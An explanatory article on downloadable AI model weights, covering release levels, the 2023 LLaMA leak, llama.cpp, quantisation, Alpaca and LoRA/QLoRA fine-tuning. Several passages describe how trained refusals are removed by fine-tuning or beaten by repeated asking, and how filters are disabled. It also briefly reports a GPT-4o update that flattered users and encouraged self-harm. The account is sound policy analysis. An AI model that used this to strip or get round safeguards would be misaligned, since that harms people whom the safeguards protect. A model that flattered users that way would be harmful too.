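# Downloadable AI model weights: local use, fine-tuning and the limits of safety filters, from LLaMA to 2026

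## What is published when a model's weights are released

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its abilities depend almost entirely on its weights, the learned numbers that, together with a short program, make up a working model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, and outsiders can use the model only through a website or a paid connection. Anthropic's Claude is a closed model in this sense. Other developers put the weights on the internet for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy of such an open-weight model can run and change it without the developer's help or knowledge.

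OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, and several research groups followed with their own models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) starts its timeline of key open-weight models with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Meta meant those weights for approved applicants only, but they soon leaked. The timeline runs through Llama 2, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek R1 to GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu published in August 2026. In October the French company Mistral put Large 4, a model with a trillion weights, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

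The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks in 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them.

### How weights produce text

A model works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model combines these numbers with its weights, by multiplication and addition, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, gives the example of "Mary had a little", which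 a trained model will very likely continue with "lamb". A chatbot works the same way, except that the text is a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the model keeps supplying the assistant's next token.

*Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) compares the weights to dials on a very big machine. The dials start in random positions, so the machine at first produces gibberish. Each training step hides the last word of a passage, compares the model's prediction with the true word, and adjusts every dial to make the true word slightly more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the predictions are good even on text that was not in the training set. No human chose any of the settings, which is a large part of why it is hard to explain a particular answer by looking at the weights.

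The program that does the multiplying can be very short. The engineer Andrej Karpathy wrote one for Meta's Llama 2 in about 700 lines of the programming language C, according to SourceForge's *llama2.c* page. Most of a model's size and expense is in its weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the company's return to open weights, reports that the larger model has 116.8 billion weights in a file of 60.8 GiB, small enough for a single high-end graphics chip with 80 GB of memory. Training that model took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 240 years on one chip, but copying it takes only as long as a large download. The copy is identical to the original. Sanderson and Sun explain that the calculation is deterministic, and answers vary only because the program picks among the likely words at random.

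Training a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. If a user types "Please write a Python function to convert from Celsius to Fahrenheit", a base model may well produce something useless, though it would probably write the function if the prompt looked like the first line of a page containing one. It will also reproduce the hate speech and dangerous information in its training text. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of its output, until it behaves like an assistant. The result is called an instruction-tuned model. Part of this later training teaches the model to decline certain requests, which is called a trained refusal.

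Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes in its house style. Each of these stages adjusts the same weights. The model's knowledge of chemistry, its politeness and its refusals are all stored in one list of numbers, so a developer cannot lock the safety training separately before publishing the rest.

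### The parts of a release

Weights are one of several items that a developer can publish or withhold. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts these items into three overlapping groups: the model itself; material that helps outsiders analyse its risks, such as training data and evaluation results; and material that helps them rebuild it, such as training code, settings and the measurements logged during training. Developers have different reasons for withholding each group. Publishing training data raises questions of copyright, consent and privacy, while publishing the material needed to rebuild a model helps competitors and possibly people who want to build something harmful.

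*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) divides a release more finely, into 17 components in three classes. The lowest class, "Open Model", requires the final weights, a description of the architecture, a technical report, evaluation results and short documents about the model and its data. The middle class adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Only the top class, "Open Science", includes the datasets, the code that prepared them and the intermediate checkpoints, snapshots of the weights at earlier points in training. A release can qualify for the lowest class without any code to run the model, but an outsider can write that code from the description of the architecture, as Karpathy did.

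OpenAI's gpt-oss release is typical of what developers publish and withhold. OpenAI released the weights of both models, the tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens), a reference program for running the models and a permissive licence. It described the training data in only a few sentences, as trillions of tokens of text with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge, filtered for hazardous material, especially on biosecurity. Outsiders can run and fine-tune the models, but they cannot inspect the training data or reproduce the models from scratch.

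A few developers publish their training records. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies checkpoints from six stages of training, the settings, the data mixture proportions, the training code and the evaluation procedures. Meta took the unusual step of releasing the engineers' logbook from the training run of OPT, a 2022 model.

### From closed to fully open

Solaiman arranged these choices on a six-level gradient, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, uses a similar scale. The table below simplifies both scales and adds a row for gated release, in which the developer gives the weights only to applicants it approves.

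| Level | What an outsider can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted application | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Hosted programming interface | Send requests from other software; sometimes fine-tune on the host's servers | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Gated release | Download the weights after approval | LLaMA (2023) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and change the weights | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 |
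| Fully open | Do all that, and also study the training data and code and repeat the training | Olmo 3, Apertus 1.5 |

The levels are less distinct in practice. A developer can gate a hosted service as well as a download, but the gate on a hosted service is stronger because the host can cut off an approved user later. Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloads, because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot see them do it, but she still counts it as a barrier. Some gates restrict access very little. To download Apertus 1.5, a Swiss public project's model, a user passes a gate that records agreement to the rules of use and gives the project a way to send updates, according to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026).

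A developer can also move along the scale over time through a staged release, in which a few parties get access first and the weights follow later. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version first, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

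A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and code, and the same standard applies to any model it was built from. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) does not count the search agent DR Tulu as fully open because its developers, who published their own weights, data and code, started from someone else's open-weight model and could not supply that model's data. Few developers meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for, which is one reason the common practice of calling such models "open source" is disputed.

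Fully open models also tend to be weaker than open-weight ones, as Xu and colleagues concede, though the gap is sometimes small. The 32-billion-weight base model in *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Seattle institute Ai2, scored within a few points of strong open-weight models on mathematics and code.

### What a host controls and a download removes

For safety, the big step on this scale is from hosting to downloading. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model on its own servers: monitor use, limit how many requests a user makes, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. None of these works on a downloaded copy. The list leaves out trained refusals, the one safeguard that is released with the weights.

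An external filter is separate software that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. A hosted service may filter both the user's request and the model's reply, and the user cannot skip either check because both run on the host's machines. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own machine and chooses whether to run any filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) considers filters well worth publishing alongside weights, but notes that anyone with the model can easily disable them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point. OpenAI tells businesses that build on gpt-oss that they may have to add their own safeguards to match the protection in its hosted products.

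Trained refusals are part of the model's own behavior rather than a separate program, so every copy keeps them unless someone removes them. A holder who can fine-tune the weights can train them away. AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for someone with the weights. In its own hacking tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this without retraining by asking again a few times. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of text models online that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

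Clever prompts still get past hosted models' refusals at a high rate, and a host that sells fine-tuning exposes those refusals to some of the same attacks that work on downloaded models. But the host also has filters behind the refusals and can monitor fine-tuning jobs, while a downloaded model has only its refusals.

Monitoring ends at the download because the text no longer passes through the developer's servers, which also makes local models attractive for private data. The developer loses the chance to catch misuse and can no longer tell what people in general do with the model. Hugging Face counts downloads (over 3 million a month for gpt-oss-120b, according to Casper and colleagues), but these counts don't show how people use the model.

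A company that hosts a model can require an account, check a customer's identity, cap the number of requests and close the account after abuse. It cannot monitor or ban someone who runs downloaded weights independently. Companies that rent out open-weight models on their own servers can apply these measures to their customers, but a customer they turn away can download the same weights and run the model without them.

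A developer can patch a hosted model for all its users because there is, in effect, only one copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it. AISI counts this as a benefit for users, because no provider can alter or retire the model they use. Whether that benefit matters more than the developer's inability to fix every copy depends on what was wrong with the old version.

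Withdrawing released weights fails in the same way. Meta took down the public demo of its science model Galactica within three days, after critics warned that it would generate disinformation. If the problem had been in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have removed its own page, and Hugging Face and GitHub could have deleted other people's uploads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such removals as a real obstacle for casual misusers, but a determined person needs only one surviving copy. Before anyone had downloaded the weights, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not add protections or revoke access afterwards.

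Since 2023 developers and governments have looked for replacements for these controls. They have gated downloads, attached licences with an acceptable use policy (a list of forbidden uses), tried to train safeguards that are harder to remove, and written laws. In early 2023 Solaiman already doubted that licences could do much against uses the licensor cannot see. Can gated downloads keep the weights from spreading for long enough to matter? Does a licence restrain anyone who intends to break it? How much work can training impose on someone who wants to remove the refusals? Whom can a law reach once the copies are on private machines?

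## February to June 2023: LLaMA's release by application and its leak

Developers had tried to control the spread of language models before LLaMA. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that it feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. It hoped the delay would give it time to test for bias and others time to prepare for misuse, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University. OpenAI published a version with 355 million weights in May. It later published versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion, partly because it had found minimal evidence of misuse. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, revived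 this kind of staged release in 2026.

In 2022 two developers relied on licences instead of delay. Meta offered OPT-175B, which has as many weights as OpenAI's GPT-3, to researchers who requested it. The licence barred commercial use, according to the model card in *OPT* (2022). BigScience, an international research collaboration, let anyone download its 176-billion-weight model BLOOM but tried to prevent harmful uses with 13 restrictions in the licence. *BLOOM* (2022) explains that BigScience released the code under a separate, ordinary open-source licence. The restrictions apply to the weights and to anything people derive from them, including fine-tuned versions and new models trained on BLOOM's output.

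### A smaller model that rivalled GPT-3

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes four models with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, all from publicly available text, mostly web pages. Training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 chips.

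These were unusually long training runs for models of this size. Earlier researchers had worked out how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, and they recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion weights. Touvron and colleagues objected that this ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Training a large model may be the cheaper way to reach a given level of performance, but a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Their 7-billion-weight model was still improving after 1 trillion tokens.

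The 13-billion-weight model, LLaMA-13B, outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although it had less than a tenth as many weights. It beat GPT-3 by 0.3 to 17.6 points on five of the seven common-sense reasoning tests for which the paper gives GPT-3 scores. The 65-billion-weight model was competitive with the best models from Google and DeepMind, but trailed them by a few points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

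LLaMA-13B's size mattered because a smaller model needs less memory. At the common two bytes per weight, a model as large as GPT-3 takes up 350 GB, while LLaMA-13B takes up 26 GB and fits on a single data-centre chip, which anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour. Anyone with the LLaMA-13B file could therefore run a model close to GPT-3 in ability without asking permission. Outsiders could use GPT-3 itself only through OpenAI's servers, and the models they could already download, such as OPT and BLOOM, were not competitive with the best closed ones.

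### The application form and the licence

Meta wanted researchers to have LLaMA's weights. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that few researchers could study large language models because training and running them took so many resources, and that this held back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on Instagram that the company was "committed to this open model of research", as Fortune (2023) reported.

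People had to apply to Meta for access to LLaMA. Meta said it would decide case by case, and it invited applications from academic researchers, industrial research laboratories, and people affiliated with government, civil society and academic organisations. Applicants filled in a Google form. According to the instructions on the project's GitHub page, *LLaMA*, Meta emailed approved applicants a download link to paste into a short script.

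The licence was stricter than BLOOM's. Under Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, recipients could use the model only for non-commercial research and could not transfer their permission to anyone else. The agreement also banned military, nuclear, surveillance and biometric uses. Its restrictions covered modified versions of the model and any data the model produced. A breach ended the permission automatically, and Meta could end it at any time. The company's stated purpose was "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

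Meta published the program for running LLaMA under the GPLv3, an open-source licence, and the paper describing the model's architecture was free to read, so outsiders lacked only the weights.

LLaMA was also a base model with no trained refusals. Meta warned in its *LLaMA Model Card* that the model could produce toxic or offensive content because it had not been trained with human feedback, and advised against building products on it without further work on the risks. Without refusals or an external filter on the recipient's machine, the application process and the licence were the only protection against misuse.

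### The leak, day by day

On Friday 3 March, one week after the announcement, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. (Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to Thursday evening, Indian time.) People who download files through a torrent also send pieces to others, so no central server has to hold the whole set. Someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's GitHub page, next to the link to the application form, to "save bandwidth".

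Links to copies of LLaMA on Hugging Face appeared on Saturday, 4 March. Around the same time, Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), got tired of waiting for the torrent to finish and looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, and it still worked. Presser published the link, and for about two hours anyone could download LLaMA directly from Meta at twenty times the torrent's speed. Then Meta disabled it. Presser took 90 minutes to put a copy of all four models (219 GB) on a storage service that does not charge for downloads, and assumed that thousands of people used it.

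On Monday 6 March, Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, which removed the copies. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users that day not to upload the weights. That week Meta gave reporters a statement, printed in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that did not deny the leak. A spokesperson wrote that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but that Meta believed its release strategy "allows us to balance responsibility and openness".

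By Wednesday 8 March, the engineer Matthew Di Ferrante had compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Meta would not discuss the leak's origin. The company said it would keep its open research practices, Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*.

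On Monday 20 March, a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's repository. Meta (2023) alleged that most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed its rights, and GitHub applied the takedown to all 403 repositories in the network. Presser's repository contained a download script rather than the weights, so the takedown made LLaMA harder to find but didn't delete anyone's copy of the weights.

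### The senators' letter

On 6 June, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg. They were the chair and the senior opposition member of the Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology. Hawley's office (2023) published the letter under the title *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After 'Leak'*.

The senators accepted much of the case for openness. They wrote that outsiders with the full model can find and fix weaknesses that they could not study as easily in GPT-4, and that open models can keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they criticized Meta for releasing LLaMA with "seemingly minimal" protections when it should have known that the weights would spread. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it.

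The senators asked nine groups of questions and wanted answers by 15 June. Several concerned the application process, including how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to stop the weights from spreading, and whether it had assessed beforehand what would happen if they spread. The senators also asked how Meta had tracked misuse since the leak, whether it had trained the model to resist abuse, and whether it had changed its policies. Another question was about keeping the weights on Meta's servers instead and letting researchers work with them there. They also asked when Meta would consider a model too capable to publish, and whether it had trained LLaMA on its customers' data.

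Some of the criticism went further than the evidence supported. The comparison with ChatGPT was between a base model and a finished product, and the senators' examples of actual misuse were mild: automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, and a Stanford chatbot whose demonstration went offline after it gave wrong and troubling answers. But the senators were right that Meta's documents left out the main risk. The model card has an ethics section on biased, offensive and false output, but it does not consider what would happen if people Meta had not approved obtained the weights.

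### Why the gate failed

A gated release works only as long as every recipient keeps the files private. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 recipients, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. Even if careful vetting makes each recipient unlikely to leak the files, a leak becomes likely once enough people have them. Meta's announcement did not say how many people it would approve. OpenAI had avoided this problem during GPT-2's staged release by sharing the larger models' weights with only a few partners.

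Meta could vet who applicants were, but it could not see what they did with the model after they were approved. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-weight model into a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, which people prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If so, this use of the model did not depend on the leak.

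Meta could not switch off the leaked copies. Presser's link pointed to Meta's servers, and Meta disabled it within two hours. But the files people had already downloaded kept working, and one of those people replaced the link the same night.

Meta could probably have identified the leaker, but only because the leaker was careless. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked model contained a unique identifier meant for catching leakers. According to Presser, the identifier was the download link, which the leaker had accidentally left in the torrent. Di Ferrante's comparison supports this, since a hidden mark in each recipient's weights would have made the leaked files differ from the official ones. Without the link, nothing in the weights would have identified the leaker. Meta could have added such marks, and they might have deterred some recipients from leaking. But identifying the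 leaker would not have recovered any copies, and Meta had no list of the people who downloaded the torrent.

Takedown notices work against companies that host files, and both Hugging Face and GitHub complied, but a torrent has no such company to notify. shawwn commented at the time that "determined hackers" could get the weights with or without a convenient script.

A similar restriction on access appears to have worked before. Meta had offered OPT-175B to researchers for ten months, and Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology firm to leak to the public. The earlier restriction likely worked because few people outside laboratories had a reason to want OPT-175B, which was weaker than LLaMA and needed at least five high-end chips with 80 GB of memory each. LLaMA's small size made it useful to researchers with little equipment, and just as attractive to everyone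 else.

If Meta had hosted the model, as the senators suggested, it would have kept control of the weights. But researchers could then have done only what Meta's interface allowed, and Meta had released LLaMA partly so that others could retrain it and look for ways to reduce its faults.

### The case for gating anyway

Meta considered research access worth some risk and did not claim that its process was leakproof. It saw an application form and a licence as a reasonable compromise between publishing the weights to everyone and keeping them in-house.

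The terms did restrain people who wanted to stay within the law. Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to make the chatbot Alpaca, but held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) noted that Vicuna, another chatbot built on LLaMA, was available only for non-commercial use. On Hugging Face, a commenter on VictorSanh's *first pass over the model card*, a proposed change to a model's description, asked whether a permissive licence was ruled out because LLaMA was not open source. In an April post about speeding up llama.cpp, a popular program for running LLaMA at home, the contributor Justine (2023) still told new users to request the weights from Meta, a month after the leak.

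The people who kept to the terms were not the ones Meta had to worry about, which weakens this defence. *Runaway LLaMA* called it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked weights while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told CyberScoop in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that the model was now "in the worst place of all" because it was still fairly closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. The licence probably kept LLaMA out of many commercial products, but it could do much less to prevent misuse, Meta's stated reason for having it, because spammers had little to fear from a licence that Meta could not enforce against them.

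It was less clear how much harm followed. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that people had been predicting this for some time and that there did not seem to be any documented cases. For a while, technical difficulty may have held back more people than the licence did, because LLaMA was a base model that took some skill to set up and most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version.

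Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more concerned about the precedent. He wrote that as more models with unknown capabilities circulate, the chance grows that someone discovers a dangerous one. He also thought Meta had a commercial motive, since open access set it apart from its competitors. The senators similarly noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

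Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that developers would find it harder to release anything if people ignored the terms of releases made in good faith. Meta still released Llama 2 in July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, and allowed most companies to use it commercially.

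## Spring 2023: running and fine-tuning a model on one's own computer

Most home computers did not have enough memory for the leaked LLaMA files, but within days hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops by storing each weight less precisely. By the end of May, researchers had fine-tuned the largest LLaMA model on a single chip.

### How much memory a model needs

A program reads LLaMA's weights again for every token it writes. Disks are slow, so the weights need to fit in the computer's memory. Their size follows from a simple rule:

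memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

The table applies the rule to the four LLaMA models. The last column gives the actual 4-bit file sizes from *quantize*, a guide to shrinking models for llama.cpp, the program that hobbyists used.

| Weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Actual 4-bit file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 3.9 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB | 7.8 GB |
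| 33 billion | 66 GB | 16.5 GB | 19.5 GB |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 32.5 GB | 38.5 GB |

A laptop with 8 GB of memory can hold the smallest model at 4 bits per weight, with room left for the operating system, but not at 16 bits. The largest model needs several data-centre chips at 16 bits, but at 4 bits it fits in the memory of an expensive laptop.

Running a model also takes working memory, which grows with the length of the text. The first version of llama.cpp set aside another 512 MB so that the 7-billion-weight model could handle 512 tokens.

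### Rounding the weights

Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantisation. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits, so the program has to round the weights. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, which multiplies the weights by a scale that stretches them over the available range, then rounds each to the nearest whole number.

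Suppose four weights are 0.70, −0.21, 0.06 and −0.33, and the program stores them as whole numbers from −7 to 7. It multiplies each weight by 10, so that the largest becomes 7, then rounds and stores 7, −2, 1 and −3. To use the weights later, it divides by 10 and gets 0.70, −0.20, 0.10 and −0.30. These are close to the originals, though the third weight is off by two thirds of its original value.

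One unusually large weight can make the rounding too coarse for the weights that share its scale. If the first weight were 7.0, the scale would be 1 and the other three weights would all round to zero. Programs therefore divide the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scale. Storing a 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, and llama.cpp's basic "4-bit" format uses 4.5 bits per weight.

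The usual measure of the damage is perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if six tokens were equally likely. In llama.cpp's tests on a standard collection of Wikipedia text, 4-bit rounding raised the perplexity of the 7-billion-weight model from 5.91 to 6.16, or about 4%. For the 13-billion-weight model, the increase was 2.5%, from 5.25 to 5.39. Rounding to 8 bits made almost no difference.

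The rounded 13-billion-weight model therefore predicted text better than the unrounded 7-billion-weight model, from a file about half the size. Dettmers and colleagues also conclude from their own tests that, when memory is limited, it is better to run a larger model at lower precision. Rounding also makes a model faster, because the computer reads less data for each token. On a MacBook, the 7-billion-weight model took 55 milliseconds per token when rounded, compared with 127 unrounded. However, perplexity is an average, so a small increase can hide larger losses on particular tasks.

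### llama.cpp

Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp on 10 March 2023, a week after the LLaMA torrent appeared. Researchers had already studied rounding language models' weights to 4 bits. Gerganov used this technique in a small program that needed no other software libraries and ran on a laptop's processor without a graphics card.

Gerganov wrote the first version of llama.cpp (2023) in an evening and commented in its notes, "I have no idea if it works correctly". At first, only the 7-billion-weight model ran, and its text usually got much worse after 30 or 40 tokens. In his sample run, he gave the model the word "If", and it wrote a short film recommendation for Star Wars fans at about 18 tokens per second.

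The British programmer Simon Willison had the 7-billion-weight model on his laptop that night and the 13-billion-weight one the next morning. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) wrote that he had expected to wait years to run a model of GPT-3's class on his own hardware. He was delighted but also listed spam and automated romance scams among the likely uses.

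Other people tried smaller devices. Over the weekend, Artem Andreenko ran the 7-billion-weight model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with 4 GB of memory, at 10 seconds per token. On Monday 13 March, Anish Thite ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and by Tuesday somebody had it running on an older Pixel 5 at one second per token (Willison, *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*). Meanwhile, a developer called cocktailpeanut had released Dalai, which reduced installation to a couple of typed commands.

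Volunteers kept improving llama.cpp. In April Justine described a change that let the program use the weights file directly from disk instead of first copying it into memory. Models loaded 100 times faster and took half as much memory. By June the program could use graphics chips from Apple and Nvidia, and offered formats from 2 to 6 bits per weight. Later versions can split a model between a graphics card and the main processor when the model doesn't fit on the card.

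The llama.cpp project did not distribute LLaMA's weights, and its maintainers warned in their mid-2023 notes, *Inference of LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, that they would immediately delete any download links. An example in the notes gives a fair idea of what the 7-billion-weight model could do. Asked to continue "Building a website can be done in 10 simple steps:", it produced ten plausible steps, from choosing a domain name to submitting the site to search engines. It then repeatedly defined a website for several paragraphs, because a base model is not specifically trained to stop when it has finished a task.

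### Alpaca: a cheap assistant

On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford announced *Alpaca*, a version of LLaMA's 7-billion-weight model that followed instructions. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, gave these as examples to text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model, and had it write 52,000 more. OpenAI charged them less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on the results for three hours on eight data-centre chips, which would cost under $100 to rent.

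Five students on the Alpaca team compared its answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. The tasks included writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result surprised the team, but the test was small and covered only single answers, and the judges had helped build Alpaca. Alpaca also made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced in 1974.

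Dettmers and colleagues later trained their own copy of the 7-billion-weight model on the Alpaca examples and had GPT-4 grade its answers to 80 questions. Its score was 64% of ChatGPT's. This is compatible with the earlier comparison to text-davinci-003, because ChatGPT was harder to match and the grading method was different. Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples taught LLaMA to answer like an assistant, but it could not give a small model much new knowledge.

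The team restricted Alpaca to academic research because LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models, and they had not designed adequate safety measures. For the public demo, they ran the model's output through OpenAI's content filter and added a hidden statistical mark so that others could recognise text from Alpaca. They later took the demo down, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". They also felt that the demo had mostly served its purpose of presenting the research.

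The team acknowledged that users could avoid the demo's safeguards by training their own version. It still published the 52,000 examples and the training recipe, reasoning that the recipe was so simple that sharing the materials added little risk. Anyone with LLaMA's weights could then make a model like Alpaca and pay only for the training run.

### Why fine-tuning needs more memory than running

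Alpaca's training was cheap, but it used eight chips with 80 GB of memory each for a 14 GB model. Someone with a single graphics card could not repeat it the same way.

A program that runs a model only has to read its weights, but fine-tuning also requires working out how to change them. For each batch of examples, the program calculates a number for every weight, called a gradient, that measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error. The usual method, Adam, also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, to limit the effect of any single batch. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) identifies these averages as a main reason fine-tuning needs so much memory.

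According to Dettmers and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA's 65-billion-weight model takes more than 780 GB of memory, six times as much as running it at 16 bits. That is about 12 bytes per weight, which two bytes for the weight itself, two for its gradient and four for each of the two averages would account for. Intermediate results from the calculation take up further memory.

### Low-rank adaptation

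Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs far fewer computing resources than training all the weights, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues developed it at Microsoft and described it in *LoRA* (2021), two years before LLaMA. They suspected that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself.

A language model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices. One step of the calculation takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a matrix *W* and passes on the result. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in *W*. LoRA keeps *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

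output = *Wx* + *BAx*

Many of the matrices in LLaMA's 7-billion-weight model have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights each. If *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, it reduces the 4,096 numbers in *x* to 8. *B*, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, turns those 8 numbers back into 4,096, which the program adds to the original output. Together, *A* and *B* contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original matrix. The rank in this example is 8. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but requires more training memory.

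Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so the product *BA* is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. The program calculates gradients to update only *A* and *B*, and it keeps running averages only for them. The original weights still have to be in memory, but training GPT-3 this way took 350 GB instead of 1.2 TB.

After training, the user can add *BA* to *W* permanently, and the model runs as fast as before. The user can instead keep the two thin matrices in a separate file, called an adapter. In one of Hu and colleagues' set-ups, a GPT-3 adapter took up 35 MB, while the full model took up 350 GB. A company could keep one copy of the model and switch between an adapter for summarising conversations and another for turning questions into database queries, two of the tasks that Hu and colleagues tested. Storing the model with a hundred such adapters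 would take about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred fully fine-tuned copies.

The restriction did little harm in their tests. On a set of eight language-understanding tasks, an older model called RoBERTa-large averaged 89.0 with LoRA and 88.9 with ordinary fine-tuning, although LoRA trained only 0.8 million numbers instead of 355 million. With LLaMA, Dettmers and colleagues found that the common practice of adding adapters to only a few of the matrices gave worse results than full fine-tuning, but adding them to every layer matched it. People can also use LoRA to make unwanted changes, such as removing a model's refusals.

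### QLoRA: fine-tuning on one graphics card

LoRA still keeps the original weights in memory, and 65 billion of them take 130 GB at 16 bits. In May 2023 Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington combined LoRA with 4-bit rounding in a method called QLoRA. It stores the original model at 4 bits, converts the weights back to 16 bits as it needs them, and trains 16-bit adapters on top. QLoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-weight model from more than 780 GB to less than the 48 GB available on a single professional graphics card.

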